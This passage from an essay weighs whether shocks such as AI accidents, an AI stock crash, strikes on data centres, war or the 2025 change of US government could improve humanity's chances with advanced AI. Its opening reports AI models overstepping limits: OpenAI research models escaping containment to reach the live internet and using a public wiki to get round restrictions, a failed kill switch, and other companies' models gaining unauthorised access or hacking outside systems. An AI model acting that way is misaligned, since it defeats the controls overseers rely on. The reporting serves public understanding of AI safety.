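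Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to systems during tests after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system because an outside testing company had set up a test incorrectly. Companies are not always the first to report such accidents. OpenAI acknowledged a problem after outside researchers found messages from its agents on a public website, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

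### The September pause

On 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The company's "kill switch" also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

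OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. According to IANS, it had also said that it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system again with simulated attacks. In August, OpenAI had announced that it was investing in using its own models to test the barriers around its research systems continuously, and that it eventually wanted severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. This time it made a simpler and more drastic change. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training.

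These changes are evidence that accidents can improve safety, but also that a single warning may not be enough, since the repairs made after July did not prevent the September accident. OpenAI was unusually well placed to respond, because it owned the systems, had engineers who could repair them and needed nobody's permission to stop. Even so, it resumed training within two weeks both times, although it kept its largest run on hold for longer. Better containment may prevent the next escape, but it could also let OpenAI build more powerful models before its next serious failure, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne fear.

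OpenAI's pauses did not slow its competitors. Governments could slow them, but had fewer measures ready. According to Axios, the US government's review process for new models was voluntary, and the government had not published the details. A report republished by the office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman, says lawmakers stepped up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. MIRI's draft treaty was more ambitious, but MIRI had no power to put it into effect. Yudkowsky's doubt that fear improves people's decisions also applies here. In addition, the US government had lost some of the AI expertise it would need to respond well.

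Repeated accidents may also make people less alarmed. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model and describing its misbehaviour in detail, but complains that "we have become numb to all this". He thinks people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment causes a practical problem. If he is right, people could get used to small accidents and come to tolerate larger ones. Early failures would then not cause the alarm that leads some pessimists to hope for them.

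## A market fall and attacks on data centres

OpenAI paused training in September and could resume whenever it chose, which it did within two weeks. A war would be harder to reverse. This matters to the argument for volatility because people who can still change course after a shock may benefit from it even when those who can't change course would not.

### The value of being able to stop

Economists call the value of being able to choose later, after learning more, *option value*. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop wild land if nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it undeveloped. Suppose a dam in a valley is worth 12. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, and everyone will learn which in a year. The valley is worth 10 on average, so a government that compares averages builds the dam. But a government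 that waits can keep the valley if it is worth 20, and otherwise build the dam a year late, when it is worth perhaps 11. Waiting is worth 15.5 on average.

A government that builds immediately cannot use what it learns later. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year. He showed that planners who consider only the average of the possible outcomes choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

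The same reasoning can count in favour of a shock. Suppose the steady path gives humanity a 16% chance of success, and a shock would change this to either 30% or 2%, with equal probability. People would soon find out which had happened. In the bad case, they might be able to halt AI development and raise the chance to 10%.

| | Good case | Bad case | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady path | | | 16% |
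| Shock, and nobody can stop | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Shock, and people can stop in the bad case | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Same, but the shock also does damage | 22% | 10% | 16% |
| Shock does damage, and nobody can stop | 22% | 2% | 12% |

If nobody can stop, the shock only spreads out the probabilities, which has no benefit by itself. Being able to stop adds four percentage points. But if the shock also damages laboratories, governments or trust badly enough to cut the good case from 30% to 22%, that gain is lost.

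People can also misjudge which case they are in. Sometimes they will carry on with a 2% chance, and sometimes they will stop and accept a 10% chance when carrying on would have given them 30%. If they are wrong more than two times in seven, they would do better to always carry on, and the power to stop is then worth nothing to them.

Volatility helps people who keep the power to choose, much as it helps the owner of a share option. Most pessimists about AI do not run a government or an AI company, so somebody else would have to stop AI development.

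### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November it closed at 24,315, more than 10% below that record, and the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4% in a day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Later that month the Nasdaq fell 10% in its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Croucher (2026) in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

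The December figure is within 1% of the 5 November figure, despite everything that happened in between. This is an example of volatility that had little effect on the final result, at least for the index as a whole.

Some companies did much worse. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, lost at least half their value between the October record and 5 November, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record high.

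Politics was one cause of the fall. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and voters had backed limits on data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connects the fall to fears that the building boom would end early. Investors also worried about high interest rates and about whether AI would ever earn back what companies were spending on it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost its chief executive to a scandal and then reinstated him. In December, the media reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter.

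The effect on spending is less clear than the effect on share prices. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States expects to add in 2028. Reuters also mentions a report that Microsoft was tightening oversight of some projects. Nvidia, which had invested in its customers and backed their loans, promised to be more selective.

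These signs of caution do not amount to a collapse. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives a consensus forecast that the largest cloud companies will raise their yearly investment from about $1 trillion in 2026 to about $2 trillion in 2030, with much slower growth in 2027. Some of these companies might welcome a reason to spend less. On one day in September, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors were starting to separate companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it.

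### What a crash would do for AI safety

In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and effective altruism, expected a crash to slow AI modestly, because investors would have less money for it and companies without revenue might fail. A 50% fall in AI shares might have added a couple of years to Todd's estimate of when transformative AI would arrive.

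A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If investment doubles between 2026 and 2030, it grows by about 19% a year. A crash that cut each year's investment by 30% would put spending about two years behind schedule. AI itself would probably be delayed by less than that, since researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, and a crash would not destroy the chips companies already have. Many of the companies that laid cables in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s went bankrupt afterwards, but Croucher points out that demand eventually caught up and the networks did not go to waste. AI chips go out of date much faster than cables, so the comparison only partly holds. Still, a rival may buy a bankrupt company's data centre cheaply.

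A crash would also hurt the people who are supposed to use the delay. Many donors to AI safety have money in AI companies, and Todd said a crash could halve their wealth. People who had warned about AI might look for a while as if they had fallen for another bubble, and politicians would feel less urgency. Todd thought this reaction was likely, though not rational. These problems would at least arrive just as the danger was receding, although a crash could cause them without delaying AI much.

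Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have the most money to give if AI advances quickly, a strategy called *mission hedging*. In a comment on Todd's post, Ebenezer Dukakis suggested that anyone pessimistic enough about alignment might do the reverse, planning for a crash and the extra time it brings, and holding investments that rise when AI shares fall. Dukakis called this "playing to your outs", the phrase Ladish had used in the 2022 dispute.

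Both strategies have a donor give up money in one possible future to have more in another, so the choice depends on where a dollar would do more good. A pessimist who thinks a fast transition is hopeless, whatever donors spend, should prefer to have more money in a slow one. Investing for that future is one of the few ways an ordinary pessimist can gain some power to choose after a shock, and it doesn't require making the shock more likely. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, simply wanted donors to sell their AI shares, because people who profit from AI companies have a reason to oppose restraining them. Todd shared that worry but pointed out that selling wouldn't protect donors very well, since their other investments would probably fall too.

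Campaigners for tighter AI rules expect a market crash to help them. AI companies would be short of money and unpopular, so their executives would have less influence over politicians, and restrictions that are impossible today might pass. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* warns that campaigners have done too little to prepare for one. It also cautions against relying on an AI accident instead, partly because one alarming enough to persuade people would mean that AI was already very powerful.

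Todd expected a crash to make legislation harder, but the campaigners expect the opposite. Who is right probably depends largely on why shares fall. If AI turns out to be less useful than investors hoped, politicians may conclude that there is nothing to regulate. If shares fall because voters have turned against data centres, the political will to regulate already exists. The 2026 fall had both sorts of causes. But voters complained mainly about things like electricity prices, and Croucher suggests that a slower build-out could ease that pressure, so a crash might reduce the anger that a pessimist was counting on.

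A company that is running out of money may also take less care over safety. OpenAI's costly new monitoring is an obvious thing to cut when revenue is nearly 20% below target. An AI company with large debts and worthless shares would have the same reason to gamble as the insolvent savings and loan associations of the 1980s, for example by rushing out a risky model. In the study of distressed American banks, most became more cautious, so AI companies might too. But regulators were watching the banks and could close them, and nobody has comparable powers over AI companies.

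It is too early to tell whether the 2026 fall has made any company less careful. A crash does seem fairly easy to reverse, which limits its benefits as well as its harm. Investors will bring the money back when AI looks profitable, whether or not it is safe. People lose jobs and savings in the meantime, and Croucher warns that the damage would be much deeper if companies began to default on their debts. In the worked example, the shock was worth having because somebody could stop AI development in the bad case, but a crash gives no one that power. It might give governments a year or two to acquire it, if they still had staff who knew how to use the time.

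### Airstrikes to enforce a ban

In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the limit as training methods improved, with no exemptions for governments or armies.

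To enforce this, he said, governments in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it built a large cluster. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. He later clarified that he was not calling for anyone to use nuclear weapons first.

Yudkowsky proposed a public rule that every country would know in advance, and if the rule worked, nobody would need to bomb anything. That differs from wanting a more volatile transition, though it does show what a pessimist may be willing to risk when the baseline looks bad enough. The proposal concerns only governments and does not support private attacks on data centres. Private attackers could not first negotiate, inspect the site or offer terms, and they would discredit those trying to persuade governments to act.

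Some readers thought the plan was worth the risk for a person almost certain of extinction but absurd for anyone who put the chance of extinction below 20%. Others replied that even a 15% chance should frighten governments more than nuclear war does.

The value of a strike depends on both the chance that AI causes extinction and how much of that risk the strike removes. Suppose someone thinks a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction, and that a strike would remove a tenth of the risk from AI. If that risk is 90%, the strike removes nine percentage points, so it is worth making if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below about 18%. If the risk is 10%, the limit is 2%. A single strike would probably remove much less than a tenth of the risk, since the country could rebuild and others could carry on, and the limits would fall in proportion. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids part of this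 problem by making the airstrike the last step in a worldwide ban, when only a few projects would be left to stop.

Critics also objected to attacking countries that had never signed the agreement. Defenders compared the plan to the treaty that bans biological weapons. They expected that if a country outside that treaty openly began building such weapons, other countries would try diplomacy, then sanctions, and perhaps finally force. They thought most small countries would give in long before force was used. A data centre inside a country with nuclear weapons is a harder case, because an airstrike on it could start a nuclear war.

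Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Neither attack led to a full-scale war, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Iraqi raid may also have backfired. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm plan to do so. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff.

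### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want some of the most dangerous AI abilities and each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret. They think a different restraint already exists, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

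If a rival came close to building superintelligence, they argue, a government would fear that the rival might lose control of it and put everyone in danger, or keep control and use it to dominate other countries. Either fear gives the government a strong reason to disable the project before it is finished. Data centres are large and hard to protect, so the government could probably succeed. A country that expects this gains little by starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the resulting standoff would delay superintelligence and prevent many of the accidents that a race would cause.

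*Superintelligence Strategy* describes steps a government could take, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. It says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep a dispute from reaching the last step, it recommends that governments agree in advance on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. It also recommends that countries promise not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation.

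In the worked example, the shock helped only if someone could stop in the bad case. Sabotage could be a way to stop somebody else's project, but it is less valuable if it may start a war. Suppose a war would leave humanity no chance of success. If sabotage has an even chance of starting one, the 10% fallback falls to 5%, and the shock is worth 17.5% instead of 20%. If the chance of war is 80%, the fallback is only 2%, and the power to stop has no value. This calculation counts only humanity's chance of success, not the deaths a war would cause.

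In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz finds the proposal interesting but doubts that the standoff exists yet. Deterrence works only if every major power takes superintelligence seriously, knows that its rivals do too, and believes they would risk a war to stop it. Governments have often failed to act on much clearer threats. North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. A government might not notice, or might prefer not to notice, how close a rival was to superintelligence. Even a real deterrent threat could fail if the rival did not believe it.

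Mowshowitz also questions whether attacks would stay limited, since missiles aimed at many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war. Quieter sabotage might delay AI development by only a few months, and it may become harder as AI systems take over more of the work and find more of the errors. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspections and agreed steps that address some of these problems. Mowshowitz accepts that these would help, but expects countries would still gain a great deal by cheating. He still thinks governments should have such a plan ready. He also criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for being too sure that one country's bid for dominance would lead to escalation. Countries have rarely made preventive strikes, and a successful one does not always start a war.

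A government could also attack a harmless project by mistake. Suppose it watches 20 large but harmless projects and has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one unjustified attack is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If inspections cut the error rate to 0.2%, the chance drops to about 4%. The inspections are therefore essential to the proposal, but they require a good deal of trust, which rivals close to sabotaging each other tend to lack.

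A country that has suffered sabotage might give up, as its attacker hopes, or it might hide its next project, as Iraq did, and hurry to finish before anyone finds it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves worry that a government afraid of losing the race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of its AI. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk at three in a million when scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A government that took the larger risk would be gambling for resurrection, as some leaders do when they are losing a war.

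MIRI's researchers reject such a standoff, but the halt they prefer would also need some way to deal with a country that refused to stop. The main difference is that under a treaty, most countries would have accepted the rule and the inspections before anyone used force, which makes it less likely that a government would mistake enforcement for the start of an invasion.

### Recovery from a great war

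If force did lead to a great war, a pessimist might still argue that the survivors would get a second chance at AI. Cities can recover quickly from destruction. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein, found that the typical Japanese city bombed by the Allies had regained its former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. But Japan had a functioning government and could trade with countries that the war had left largely intact.

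A nuclear war between major powers would leave far less outside help. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Other scientists think much less soot would rise high enough to do this, so the death toll could be far lower.

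Even the higher estimate leaves billions of people alive. In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50% or 90% of humanity, and judged it very unlikely that either would lead directly to extinction. The survivors would live in many places and could use the food, tools and books that the dead had left behind. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill also expects that civilisation would probably recover, but worries that people have already used up much of the coal that is easiest to dig, which might make it much harder to industrialise again. These are careful guesses about an event with no precedent, since past collapses were regional.

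Even if civilisation recovered from a war, the war would improve humanity's long-run prospects only if the second attempt at AI were more likely to go well than the first. Suppose the steady path gives a 16% chance of success, and the survivors of a war have an 80% chance of rebuilding an advanced civilisation. Their attempt would then need a 20% chance of success just to keep those prospects the same, and billions of people would have died in the war.

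Whether 20% is plausible depends on why the first attempt looked so bad. A pessimist who thinks alignment is too hard has little reason to expect the survivors to solve it. One who blames haste and competition has more reason for hope, since a war would probably wreck the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced AI chips, and rebuilding them would give the survivors decades to think. But the published research on how to build AI would be much easier to preserve than the factories, and some trained models might survive too. The survivors could then start with most of the knowledge needed to build dangerous AI.

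They would also start with whatever enemies the war had left them, and Tomasik expected a race to build powerful AI in that situation. If the war had begun with an attack on a data centre, every surviving government would have learned that AI was worth fighting over and that the next project should be built underground.

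## The change of US government in 2025

An election is a far milder shock than a war, and voters can usually reverse it a few years later. But it can still change a country's course sharply, and some people choose a candidate because they hope it will. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 changed both US AI policy and the staff who carry it out. It is therefore a real example of a political upset that could have left a government better or worse prepared for dangerous AI.

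### Gambling on an unknown president

On 11 September 2001, passengers on the hijacked United Airlines Flight 93 fought to take back the cockpit. The plane crashed and everyone aboard died, but they would almost certainly have died if they had not fought. In *The Flight 93 Election* (2016), the conservative writer Michael Anton argued that American conservatives were in the same position. He compared a Hillary Clinton presidency to Russian roulette with a semi-automatic pistol, which leaves no chance of an empty chamber. With Trump, he wrote, "you can spin the cylinder and take your chances".

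Anton aimed much of the essay at fellow conservatives who described a country in steep decline and then proposed small policies such as another tax credit. He thought it was inconsistent to believe both that things were so bad and that small changes would be enough. But small steps can be the best available even when things are very bad, as Yudkowsky argued about AI when he told people to count doublings of the odds of survival.

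Anton thought Trump had the right positions on immigration, trade and war, so he expected a better average outcome as well as a wider spread, much like the bold player at the roulette table. His essay also cites another conservative, Charles Kesler, whose argument was closer to a pure gamble. Kesler had said that Trump's policies would be sounder than Clinton's even if Trump had picked them at random, a remark Anton called ungenerous.

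He repeated the argument in a 2020 book, according to Claremont Review of Books' *The Finger in the Dike Election*. Democrats used similar language. Law & Liberty quotes Joe Biden calling Trump an "existential threat to America" and Beto O'Rourke warning of the "end of this democracy" if Trump stayed in office. Trump lost in 2020 and won in 2024, and Democrats won the midterms in 2026. Neither party's defeats have been final so far, although either side could still be right about the damage done while the other held power.

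Yudkowsky was among those who opposed Trump in 2016 because they expected a wide spread of outcomes. According to *Yudkowsky vs Trump*, a reader's summary, he had taken part in a serious simulation of international diplomacy and was impressed by how much skilled work it takes to avoid a nuclear war. He concluded that the existing order is fragile and that most large departures from it are disasters, so a candidate who promises to overturn it will probably make things worse. He later made the same objection to desperate schemes for surviving AI.

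According to the summary, Scott Alexander made more or less the same argument that year. He addressed conservatives and gave reasons to fear a Trump presidency "even if I agreed with him about the issues", a line quoted in *Scott’s 2024 anti-Trump endorsement begs the question (and does little else)*, a hostile reply to a later post. He was separating the quality of a candidate's policies from the risk of electing that candidate.

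A commenter on the summary disagreed about which candidate was the gamble. The commenter cared mainly about American prosperity, thought nuclear war with Russia was the only serious danger to it, and judged Clinton more likely to start one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson came closest to describing the choice in statistical terms. In *Daddy, why didn't you blog about Trump?*, he said that a presidency under Ted Cruz, one of Trump's Republican rivals, would almost certainly be "very bad", while one under Trump might be less bad but might also be too bad to fit on the chart. Aaronson rejected the option with the wider range of outcomes because he thought things could still get much worse.

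Benjamin Ross Hoffman opposed Trump in 2016 but later changed his mind. In *Why I am no longer anti-Trump*, he still expects Trump to intend gross harm, but he now thinks much less of the establishment that Trump threatens, so he finds the same risk more acceptable.

### Predictions about AI policy

Before the 2024 election, the economist Samuel Hammond argued in *The EA Case for Trump 2024* that Trump would be better for innovation. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.) He welcomed any shake-up of federal research funding that let "high-variance and heterodox thinkers" thrive, even if some strange ideas got money too. Wanting variance in research funding is sensible because a government funds thousands of projects and can keep the few that succeed, as a venture capitalist does. The same reasoning doesn't apply to testing dangerous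 AI models, because the government has only one office for that.

Hammond also reported that the people planning a second Trump administration took the risks of AGI seriously. One critic thought his argument about immigration amounted to saying that the system was too broken to get worse, and replied that it could get much worse, which is the usual weakness of such arguments.

After the election, the policy analyst Dean Ball made a hopeful case in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. He thought the Biden administration had added unrelated goals to every programme. For example, official guidance on AI risk suggested that companies consult environmental groups and other outsiders about how their systems affect equity and the planet. Ball thought this had turned many Republicans against AI safety as a whole. A Republican government could instead hire good technical people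 and let them study a few major dangers. He called this an opportunity rather than a prediction, and said it would take effort and compromise.

Other people who wanted safer AI expected deregulation and little interest in treaties, though some also expected Trump to be less committed than most Republicans to the party's positions. In the discussion of *Why the 2024 Election Matters, the AI Risk Case for Harris*, a commenter worried about who would be in charge of deploying AGI and negotiating with other countries over it. Another suggested it might even help if Trump was less willing to defend Taiwan, because a Chinese invasion would destroy the main source of advanced chips and slow AI down. This is the most basic argument for volatility, and it doesn't account for the harm the war itself would do.

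In February 2026, the journalist Robert Wright described a more hopeful possibility in his newsletter, Nonzero. He thinks AI cannot be made safe without cooperation between the United States and China. He also thinks Trump has few fixed beliefs and will change course when something proves unpopular, as he had just done over an immigration operation in Minneapolis. An AI calamity that alarmed people without killing many might therefore push Trump into deals with China that a more ideological president would refuse. Wright admitted that the calamity was also an assumption.

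### The federal government's AI staff

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the largest AI models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his term. Three days later he signed his own order, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

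The government's main office for testing advanced models was the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had created it in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute was small; Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. That year, the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025.

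On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The new centre would work with companies on voluntary tests, look for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and assess foreign models. This narrower job resembles the focused work that Ball had hoped for. Britain had similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

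The government also lost staff. Trump froze federal hiring on his first day, and agencies began to dismiss staff who were still on probation. New federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two, when they are easiest to dismiss. The Biden administration had hired more than 250 AI specialists by October 2024, so many of the government's AI staff were still on probation. In February 2025, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 people. NIST dismissed roughly 70 that spring, but others accepted offers to resign.

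About 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025 and 68,000 joined, according to Scott Kupor, who ran its personnel office. These totals do not show how many AI specialists left. The administration wanted a smaller and cheaper civil service that would follow the elected president's policies. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the cuts planned at NIST would severely damage the government's ability to study AI safety at the time it most needed to.

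The government continued to evaluate AI models, but it soon had to recruit specialists to replace people it could have kept. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading researchers and evaluate the most advanced models for threats to national security. That autumn, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December, the personnel office announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists who would serve for two years.

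### How organisations forget

Large departures of this kind are unusual after an American election. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees were replaced when a new president took office, but career staff showed no such pattern. The study also gives some support to presidents who want staff who share their politics. When officials who manage government contracts worked under a president of the other party, their cost overruns were about 8% higher than average, perhaps because they were less motivated.

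Replacing staff also has drawbacks. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studies close elections for mayor in Brazil. Where a new party narrowly won, it replaced more head teachers and teachers in the schools the mayor controlled, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Scores did not fall in nearby schools outside the mayor's control. The drop is modest, but it may be larger for staff with rarer skills, since a town can usually find another teacher.

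Rare skills are harder to replace, because experts seldom write down everything they know. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapon designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers had textbooks, computer programs and records of past tests, but they still relied on judgement that took years of designing and testing to acquire. Newcomers learned it mostly by working beside older colleagues. Soviet scientists needed four years after the war to test a copy of the American bomb, even though spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that a shortage of uranium and plutonium explains part of that delay. They concluded that if the laboratories stopped work for long enough, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

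The United States later had to do something like this with Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in a warhead carried by submarines. A plant in Tennessee made it from 1975 to 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the warhead, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a delay of at least a year and $69 million in extra costs.

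Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product was faulty. According to a 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory account, they eventually found that the material needed an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients, and that a modern cleaning step was removing it. The original workers had never known this, so they could not have recorded it, however thorough their notes.

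Testing AI models probably involves some unwritten judgement too. A tester learns to tell whether a model that fails a task could have done it, and which people at a company will answer questions honestly. But the comparison with weapons is limited, because AI changes so quickly that a method from 2023 may be of little use in 2026, and because companies and independent testers employ many people with current skills. A government that lost its AI staff could rebuild faster than the weapons plant did, if it could pay enough and persuade people that their jobs would last.

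A shock that scattered an AI company's researchers would also destroy some of their unwritten knowledge, which could slow a dangerous project. A pessimist might welcome that. However, the 2025 cuts were to the government and did not break up the companies' teams.

### The agreements of 2026

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

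The government also began to negotiate with China. In September it announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

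Wright's forecast now looks quite good. Twenty months after he revoked the reporting rules, the president was asking companies to submit to audits and discussing limits with China. In between, AI agents had escaped from OpenAI, which is roughly the alarming but survivable accident Wright had imagined. The people who feared the change of government were also partly right, since voluntary promises had replaced compulsory reports.

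Flexibility makes a president's commitments less credible in diplomacy. A reader of Nonzero who agreed with Wright's logic doubted that China or anyone else could put much faith in a position Trump took, because he might drop it. The other side will offer less to a president who can easily be talked into an agreement, because he can be talked out of it too.

It is much harder to say whether the upset of 2025 caused the turn of 2026, because nobody can observe the presidency that Kamala Harris would have had. Her administration might have kept the reporting rules and the staff, faced the same accidents and reached stronger agreements sooner. It might also have faced a Republican Congress that treated AI safety as a Democratic cause, and made no progress with China. The Brazilian study could estimate the effect of a change of party because it compared many towns where the vote was almost tied,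 whereas the United States had only one election.

Britain renamed its institute in the same year without mass dismissals, which suggests that a government can narrow its AI work without losing the people who do it. The comparison is only partial, because Britain has no leading AI company of the same size to regulate and cannot negotiate with China on equal terms, so it is little help in judging the Accord. One case is enough to refute the claim that this administration would never ask AI companies for safety commitments, but not to show that electing a disruptive government makes such commitments more likely on average.

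### Bold policies need people

Even if the upset made the US government more open to bold policies, those policies would still have to work once adopted. In a simple model, this takes four tasks: writing clear rules, testing models, inspecting companies and responding when one breaks the rules. If all four must go well, and each has the same independent chance of doing so, even a modest loss of skill makes a policy much less likely to work. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

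| Government | Chance of adopting the policy | Chance that each task goes well | Chance that the policy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% | 90% | 6.6% |
| More open, same staff | 30% | 90% | 19.7% |
| More open, weaker staff | 30% | 70% | 7.2% |
| More open, much weaker staff | 30% | 60% | 3.9% |

Tripling the chance of adoption is very valuable if the staff remain equally capable. If each task's chance of success falls from 90% to 70%, almost all of the gain disappears, and if it falls to 60%, the government would have done better to stay steady. New openness is therefore worth less when fewer people can carry out the policies, though it can still be worth something.

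Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, is an example of the second row. Hammond estimates that it saved 140,000 American lives by making vaccines available sooner, and doubts that a more cautious government would have tried anything so large. The boldness came from politicians, but they could call on experts who had prepared. White House economists had studied faster vaccine production before the pandemic, and Trump signed an order based on their work in September 2019. Officials at the drug regulator had already been looking for ways to approve medicines more quickly.

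A disruptive leader may have trouble keeping such people. In his 2024 endorsement, Alexander described how Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, fired competent officials because they sometimes disagreed with him, and then had nobody to stop his bad ideas. Alexander argued that each broken norm moved the US a little in that direction, though he did not claim that Trump was the same as Chávez. *Scott’s 2024 anti-Trump endorsement begs the question (and does little else)* replied that several people had supported Trump in 2016 because they thought he took good advice on subjects he did not know. If they are right, a government can be disruptive without becoming less competent. The cuts of 2025 were much less selective than Chávez's, since they often removed people for being new.

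A president can change a policy quickly, but training a good inspector may take years, and public alarm can fade before the inspector is ready. Private auditors can fill some of the gap, as the Accord intends. But the government still needs someone who can tell a thorough audit from a flattering one, especially if the companies choose and pay their own auditors. The companies also have to hire those auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.
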